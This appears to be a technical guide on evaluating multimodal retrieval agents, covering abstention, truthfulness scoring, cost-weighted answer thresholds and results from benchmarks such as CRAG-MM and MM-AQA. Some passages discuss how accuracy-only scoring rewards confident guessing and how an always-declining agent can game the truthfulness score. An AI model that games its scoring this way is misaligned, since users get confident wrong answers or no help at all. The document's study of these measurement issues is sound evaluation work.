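| The search found nothing useful | "I found nothing about this church. A photograph of the entrance or a sign might help." |
| Two sources disagree | "This is Saint Martin's. An encyclopedia gives 1764 and the parish website gives 1791. I couldn't find out why they differ." |
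| The photograph is too blurred | "This could be Saint Martin's or Saint Anne's. Both date from the eighteenth century, but I need a sharper photograph to tell you the year." |
| The search tool broke down | "My search isn't working, so I couldn't check. Please try again later." |
| An earlier answer was wrong | "I told you that this was Saint Anne's, from 1720. That was a mistake, because the spire doesn't match. I don't yet know which church it is." |

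## Measuring coverage against error and choosing how often to answer

An agent that withholds the look-alike's date will sometimes withhold a correct date too. To judge whether this is worthwhile, a designer can measure how many right and wrong answers the agent withholds, but must also decide how much worse a wrong date is than no date.

### The same questions with five kinds of evidence

If an agent gives a wrong date in an ordinary test, the search may have missed the right article or the model may have misread it. To tell these causes apart, a designer can skip the search, give the model chosen evidence, and ask each question five times with the same photograph and wording.

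| Evidence given | For the church | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Right evidence | The article on the right church | 1764 |
| Right evidence plus distractors | The same article, the look-alike's article and a page on baroque towers | 1764 |
| Distractors only | The page on baroque towers and one on the village, neither with a date | Decline |
| No evidence | Nothing | Decline |
| A wrong entity's evidence | The look-alike's article | Decline |

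The drop in right answers from the first row to the second measures the effect of distractors. The fourth row shows what the model can answer from parametric knowledge. The designer should count right answers in the third, fourth and fifth rows separately, because the evidence doesn't support them. As with verifiers, comparing the third and fifth rows shows whether the agent notices when the evidence is about the wrong church or only when the date is missing. For the fifth row, the designer should also record the wrong answer in each look-alike's article and count how often the agent repeats it.

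The agent's own image search is a good source of look-alikes if the right entity is removed from the index. The top result is then the one the agent is most likely to mistake for the right entity in use. Someone has to check that it shows a different building with a different date, because if both buildings date from 1764, the agent's answer will be correct even if it used the wrong one.

*MRAG-Suite* (Ji, 2025) used the first three kinds of evidence on eight sets of questions about photographs, charts, slides and documents. The distractors were items that an image-matching model rated as similar to the right ones. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, on four of the sets.

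| Score (%) | Distractors only | Right evidence plus distractors | Right evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents | 1.2 | 29.1 | 31.3 |
| Technical plots | 5.9 | 33.8 | 41.4 |
| Fine details in photographs | 14.8 | 26.9 | 27.3 |
| Animals and objects | 30.9 | 29.6 | 29.8 |

On documents and plots, the model clearly needed the right evidence, and distractors lowered its score by 2.2 and 7.6 points. On animals and objects, the evidence made almost no difference. The model may have answered those questions from parametric knowledge, so we can learn little from them about how it uses evidence.

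Ji's design is more useful than the reported scores. Ji didn't score abstentions, so a score of 1.2% with distractors only could come from a model that declined nearly every question or from one that answered nearly every question wrongly. Some of the other results look like mistakes. Pixtral-12B scored 25.6% on one dataset with distractors only but 0.9% with the right evidence, and another model's overall accuracy is listed as 47.8% in the text, although none of its scores in the corresponding table exceeds 34.6%.

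A test needs questions without evidence because products that are almost equally reliable on ordinary questions can differ widely in how often they answer when evidence is weak. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compares commercial text-only products, including on questions whose answers are missing from their documents. On 3,000 ordinary questions, CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers and Gemini gave 70. In a set of 54 trials where retrieval was weak, Gemini answered 53, while CustomGPT.ai answered 9 and OpenAI's product answered 12. The paper attributes most of the risk to how each product decides whether to answer when it has little evidence.

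### Recognizing an abstention

A program also has to detect when an agent has declined. Madhusudhan and colleagues searched each response for phrases from a fixed list. This method is simple and repeatable, but it could count "I don't know who designed it, but it was built in 1720" as an abstention. It could also miss a refusal that uses none of the listed phrases.

In Berhanu and Troncy's KDD Cup 2025 entry, described in *EURECOM Participation @ CRAG-MM 2025 Challenge* (2025), the model was supposed to say "I don't know", but it sometimes began with "I'm not able to provide", which the contest scored as a wrong answer. They therefore compared the first sentence of each response with a list of standard refusals and replaced the response if the similarity was at least 0.7. For example, a refusal about insufficient information scored 0.80, and an ordinary answer about chamomile scored 0.44.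 The check still missed some refusals because their wording was too unusual.

A designer can avoid most of this by having the agent return a label such as "answered", "no evidence" or "wrong entity" separately from its text. Someone still has to read a sample of the responses, since an agent can choose "no evidence" and then mention 1720 in the text. The designer should also decide before the test how to score partial answers such as "eighteenth century".

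Automatic judges also make mistakes when grading answers. *CRAG-MM* reports that its judge, GPT-4o, was 99.1% accurate. The judge identified every abstention, but it marked about 9% of the right answers as wrong, and only 68.1% of the answers it marked wrong were actually wrong. These rates are consistent only if about 86% of the responses in the judge's test were abstentions, which were easy to classify. On the other responses, its accuracy works out to about 91%. If the same error rates hold elsewhere, a system reported to give 49 right and 17 wrong answers per hundred questions really gives about 52 right and 14 wrong.

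### Thresholds and the number of questions

A threshold chosen on the test questions will look better than it is. Madhusudhan and colleagues acknowledge this for one of their methods, in which Claude rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and the system declined to answer if the rating was at or below a cutoff. The best cutoff was 1 on the picture questions and 4 on the document questions, so a cutoff chosen on one set would have worked badly on the other.

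Chance adds to the problem when a designer tries many settings and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and each gives 49% right and 17% wrong answers. On 100 questions, the truthfulness score of a single setting has a standard error of about 0.075. If the ten sampling errors were independent, the top-scoring setting would on average appear about 0.12 better than it is. In practice the errors are correlated because all the settings are tested on the same questions, so the exaggeration is smaller, but not zero.

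Developers should use one group of questions to develop the agent, another to set the threshold and a third for a single final test. The groups should contain different entities, not just different photographs. If the same church appears in the final test and an earlier group, the agent may score well because it has learned about that church.

For the system in this example, the 95% margin of error on the truthfulness score is about 0.15 with 100 questions, 0.07 with 400 and 0.03 with 1,900. Estimating selective error equally precisely takes more questions, because only the answered ones count. An agent that answers 60 of 400 questions and gets 12 wrong has a selective error of 20%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

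Comparing two versions of an agent on the same questions makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose that, on 400 questions, a new check withholds 30 wrong answers and 10 right ones and changes nothing else. The total truthfulness score rises by 20 points, with a margin of error of about 12, so the improvement is probably real. If the designer had tested each version on a different set of 400 questions, the margin would have been about 40 points and the result inconclusive.

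### CRAG-MM as a test of the whole agent

The five-part test doesn't show how often each kind of evidence occurs, so the designer also has to run the agent with its real search tools. *CRAG-MM*, published in October 2025, does this with 6,462 single questions and 1,956 conversations. Most of its 7,943 pictures come from smart glasses, and some are dark, blurred, rotated or partly blocked by design.

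The builders also made the searches misleading on purpose. For each photograph in one group of questions, they added up to 30 similar-looking images of other entities to the image index, and they removed the photographs used in the questions. The index covers 93% of the entities in the questions, but a search with the whole photograph found the right entity only 52% of the time. Cropping by hand raised that to 58%. For the web search, they included pages about similar entities, such as a Toyota RAV4 when the question concerned a Volkswagen Tiguan.

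The benchmark scores single questions by truthfulness. The results below are percentages, with truthfulness on the same scale. The models have since been superseded.

| System | Right | Declined | Wrong | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no retrieval | 37.4 | 43.7 | 19.0 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5 mini, image search | 39.3 | 43.9 | 16.8 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5 mini, image and web search | 48.7 | 34.1 | 17.2 | 31.5 |
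| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no retrieval | 30.9 | 28.9 | 40.2 | −9.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, image and web search | 30.7 | 0.9 | 68.4 | −37.7 |
| Winner of the KDD Cup | 29.3 | 61.2 | 9.6 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, its own search | 58.2 | 3.1 | 38.7 | 19.5 |
| GPT-5, its own search | 62.7 | 6.8 | 30.5 | 32.2 |

GPT-5 mini was the best model without retrieval, and the system built on it was the best of the simple systems. Image search alone raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by only two points, while web search helped much more.

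For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, retrieval replaced abstentions with wrong answers and added no right ones. The prompt instructed the model to use information about a retrieved entity only if it was confident that the same entity was in the picture, but this evidently didn't prevent the wrong answers. The benchmark breaks down its results by picture quality, question type and popularity, but not by whether the search had returned the wrong entity, so it's unclear how many of the errors came from look-alikes.

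The truthfulness scores of GPT-5 with its own search and GPT-5 mini with the simple system differed by only 0.7 points, well within the margin of error for a test of roughly 1,900 questions. But GPT-5 answered 93% of the questions and got 33% of its answers wrong, while GPT-5 mini answered 66% and got 26% wrong. The contest winner isn't strictly comparable with either, since its results come from a separate set of questions and it had to use a small model.

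Some of the finer breakdowns are based on few photographs. Reported scores are low for photographs in which something blocks the view, but the benchmark has only 124 of these. If they are spread evenly, about 37 are in the public test set, and the margin of error on an accuracy near 50% would be about 16 percentage points.

In conversations, the best simple system scored 42.5 on truthfulness and GPT-5 scored 45.0. A conversation ends after two consecutive wrong or missing answers, and every remaining turn counts as missing. An agent that abstains twice in a row can therefore miss later questions that it could have answered. Of the winner's conversations, 65.9% ended early, compared with 26.9% of GPT-5's.

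### What different scores reward

Many tests report only accuracy, which scores both a wrong answer and an abstention as zero. If an agent that doesn't know when the church was built has a 5% chance of guessing the right year, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and abstaining earns none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), comparing models to students who guess in an exam. They argue that developers who train and select models by such scores encourage confident errors. They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions, so that a model can decide when an answer is worth the risk.

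*CRAG-MM* shows that the choice of score can change which system ranks higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro has higher accuracy than the simple GPT-5 mini system (58.2% against 48.7%) but lower truthfulness (19.5 against 31.5), because it gave more than twice as many wrong answers. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have picked Gemini, though these results can't show that accuracy scores caused it to answer so readily.

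The truthfulness score has the opposite weakness. An agent that declines every question scores zero, which beats 15 of the 27 combinations of model and search that *CRAG-MM* tested on single questions with its simple systems. A zero would also have beaten Berhanu and Troncy's system, which scored −0.205, −0.176 and −0.081 on the contest's three tasks. The organizers knew about this loophole and set a hidden limit on abstention.

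Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already raised the problem in *Revisiting the Solution of Meta KDD Cup 2024* for the text-only version of the contest, where two baseline systems also scored below zero. Their entry came second in two tasks and declined whole categories of questions. For example, it never answered questions about fast-changing facts in film or music, because it had no live source for them. This policy is reasonable if the agent would mostly be wrong, but it would also discard any right answers in those categories.

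Scoring silence as zero is defensible. If a wrong date does as much harm as a right one does good, a tourist is better off with no agent than with one that is wrong more often than right. But an agent that says nothing and one that gives 30 right and 30 wrong answers both score zero, so a designer should also report coverage and selective error, or set a minimum coverage in advance.

### The break-even rule

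Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. If the agent is right with probability p, an answer earns on average

p − c(1 − p)

This is positive when p(1 + c) is greater than c, so the agent should answer only if

p > c / (1 + c)

The truthfulness score sets c at 1, so answering raises the expected score when the answer is more likely right than wrong. With c = 3 the agent needs to be more than 75% confident, and with c = 9 more than 90%. Accuracy sets c at 0, so any guess that has a chance of being right raises the expected score. The designer can choose c by asking how many right answers are worth giving up to avoid one wrong one. That number might be one or two for the age of a church, but could be hundreds for the identity of a tablet.

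If abstaining also loses d points, because the tourist then has to look up the date, the threshold becomes (c − d)/(1 + c). With c = 1 and d = 0.2, the agent should answer when its probability of being correct is above 40%.

To apply the rule, the designer groups answers by confidence and measures how many are right in each group. Here is an invented example with 100 questions.

| Confidence group | Right | Wrong | Selective error if the agent answers this group and those above |
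|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 39 | 1 | 2.5% |
| High | 20 | 5 | 9.2% |
| Medium | 9 | 6 | 15% |
| Low | 5 | 15 | 27% |

With c = 1, the agent should answer all but the lowest group, for a coverage of 80%. With c = 3 it should answer the top two groups, and with c = 9 only the first. The rule applies to each group separately. With c = 9, the second group earns 20 points and loses 45, so the agent should decline to answer it, even though the top two groups together are right 90.8% of the time, above the required 90%.

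The same calculation works for choosing between finished systems. Three of the systems tested on *CRAG-MM* would score the following points per 100 questions.

| System | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, its own search | 47.5 | 32.2 | 1.7 | −28.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, image and web search | 40.1 | 31.5 | 14.3 | −2.9 |
| Winner of the KDD Cup | 24.5 | 19.7 | 10.1 | 0.5 |
| Declining everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

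GPT-5 is the best choice when the penalty for an error, c, is low. GPT-5 mini becomes the best choice at a c of about 1.05, and the contest winner at about 2.6. Once c is much above 3, declining every question is better than using any of the three. These crossing points are approximate because the contest winner was tested on different questions.

### What a gain in accuracy costs

The results in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations in Multimodal Systems through Retrieval-Augmented Reliability-Aware Inference* (Hariharan, Xu and Yan, 2026) show why accuracy among answered cases isn't enough. The system classifies a picture by finding the five most similar images in a collection of about 130,000 and weighing their labels. It declines to answer if the similarity of the closest match, or the average similarity of all five, is too low. The test used 5,000 pictures from 100 categories, so it measured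 recognition, not question answering.

The accuracy of the accepted answers rose from 85.84% to 88.88%, and the system still answered 89.04% of the cases. To find how many correct answers the system withheld, we need the number of right and wrong answers behind these percentages.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering everything | 4,292 | 708 | 5,000 |
| Answered with the check | 3,957 | 495 | 4,452 |
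| Withheld by the check | 335 | 213 | 548 |

Per 100 pictures, the check avoids 4.3 wrong answers and loses 6.7 right ones. It pays only if

4.3 × c > 6.7

or c is above about 1.6. Given the size of the sample, the true value is probably between 1.3 and 1.9. The break-even rule gives the same result, because 61% of the withheld answers were right, and withholding them makes sense only if the required confidence is above 61%. The truthfulness score, with c = 1, falls from 0.72 to 0.69.

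Hariharan and colleagues say their selective error, the error rate on the pictures the system answered, fell from 14.16% to 11.12%. The share of all pictures that the system got wrong fell further, from 14.16% to 9.9%, partly because it answered fewer of them.

The researchers set the threshold at the 10th percentile of similarity scores among the validation pictures, without weighing how harmful errors are. They describe no separate test set. A lower threshold would withhold fewer pictures, probably the least reliable ones, so it might be worthwhile at a lower c. We can't check this from their published averages.

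The reliability score also can't be used directly as p in the break-even rule. The withheld answers had an average score of 0.81, but only 61% were right. With c = 3, an agent that used the score as p would answer these cases, because 0.81 is above the 0.75 threshold, and it would lose points. A designer has to convert scores into measured accuracy first, as in the confidence groups above.

The check also wouldn't do much about the look-alike. Hariharan and colleagues point out that all their signals come from the same five images, so a consistent mistake in the search can make every signal look strong. The system declined to name an airplane because its collection contained no airplanes and the search returned birds and sharks. If the search had returned five pictures of the wrong church, the system might have accepted the wrong name with complete confidence.

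### How the mix of questions changes the answer

A safeguard that helps in one setting can hurt in another, because the answers it withholds when the evidence is good differ from those it withholds when the evidence is bad. MM-AQA, the benchmark on which a verifier made Claude Sonnet 4.5 much more cautious, provides enough detail to calculate the effect. The figures below are for its image portion with the standard prompt.

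The published rates don't include the share of answerable questions that Claude got wrong, but we can calculate it from them. With the verifier, Claude abstained on 65.0% of all 553 questions, or about 359. It abstained on 82.9% of the 253 unanswerable ones, or about 210. That leaves about 150 abstentions on the 300 answerable questions, or 49.9%. Claude answered 38.2% of the 300 correctly, so it got the remaining 11.9% wrong. Without the verifier, it abstained on practically none of the answerable questions and got 39.3% wrong.

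| Rate (%) | Claude alone | With verifier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions, right | 60.7 | 38.2 | −22.5 |
| Answerable questions, wrong | 39.3 | 11.9 | −27.4 |
| Unanswerable questions, answered | 98.8 | 17.1 | −81.7 |

Let u be the share of unanswerable questions. The verifier pays if c is greater than the right answers lost divided by the wrong answers avoided:

c > 22.5(1 − u) / [27.4(1 − u) + 81.7u]

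If half the questions are unanswerable, the verifier loses 11.3 right answers per hundred questions and avoids 13.7 + 40.9 = 54.6 wrong ones, so it is worth using when c is above about 0.2. If 5% are unanswerable, it loses 21.4 right answers and avoids 26.0 + 4.1 = 30.1 wrong ones, so it is worth using only when c is above about 0.7.

Leaving out the wrong answers to answerable questions would badly distort the second result. The verifier would seem to avoid only 4.1 errors, and the required c would be 5.2. A designer who tests abstention only on unanswerable questions and accuracy only on answerable ones could easily make this mistake.

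Applying the same formula to other rates shows how much the result depends on the model and the starting point. Each number is the value of c above which the verifier is worth using.

| Share of unanswerable questions | Claude, compared with Claude alone | Claude, compared with a strict prompt | GPT-5, compared with GPT-5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
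| 25% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

GPT-5's verifier removed few wrong answers from the answerable questions, so its value depends much more on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. The middle column compares the verifier with the strict prompt that threatened the designer with prison. That prompt had already stopped many unsupported answers while blocking almost no correct ones. A second safeguard adds value only by catching errors that the first would have let through, so the designer should add the cheapest one first and then measure how many more errors the next one catches.

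The verifier is worth using only when c is high enough to justify the lost answers but low enough that the agent should still answer at all. If half the questions are unanswerable, Claude with the verifier gives 19.1 right and 14.5 wrong answers per hundred questions, so silence would be better once c is above 1.3. With 5% unanswerable, this upper limit is about 3.0.

MM-AQA has no questions that come with an intact article about a look-alike. Suppose such questions make up a tenth of the tourist's questions, and the agent answers all of them wrongly with or without the verifier. If 5% of the remaining questions are unanswerable, the verifier is still worth using when c is above 0.7, because the look-alike questions affect both versions of the agent equally. But the upper limit on c falls from 3.0 to about 1.6, which a designer who compared only the two versions would miss.

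The shares have to come from real use. The designer can take a random sample of users' questions, run the search, and have people mark whether the evidence is right, missing or about the wrong entity. If 15 of 300 questions are unanswerable, the true share is probably between 3% and 8%, so GPT-5's verifier becomes worth using at some value of c between about 1.4 and 2. For an agent that answers tourists, the sample should cover more than one season and include village churches as well as famous ones, since the search is most likely to return a look-alike for a village church.
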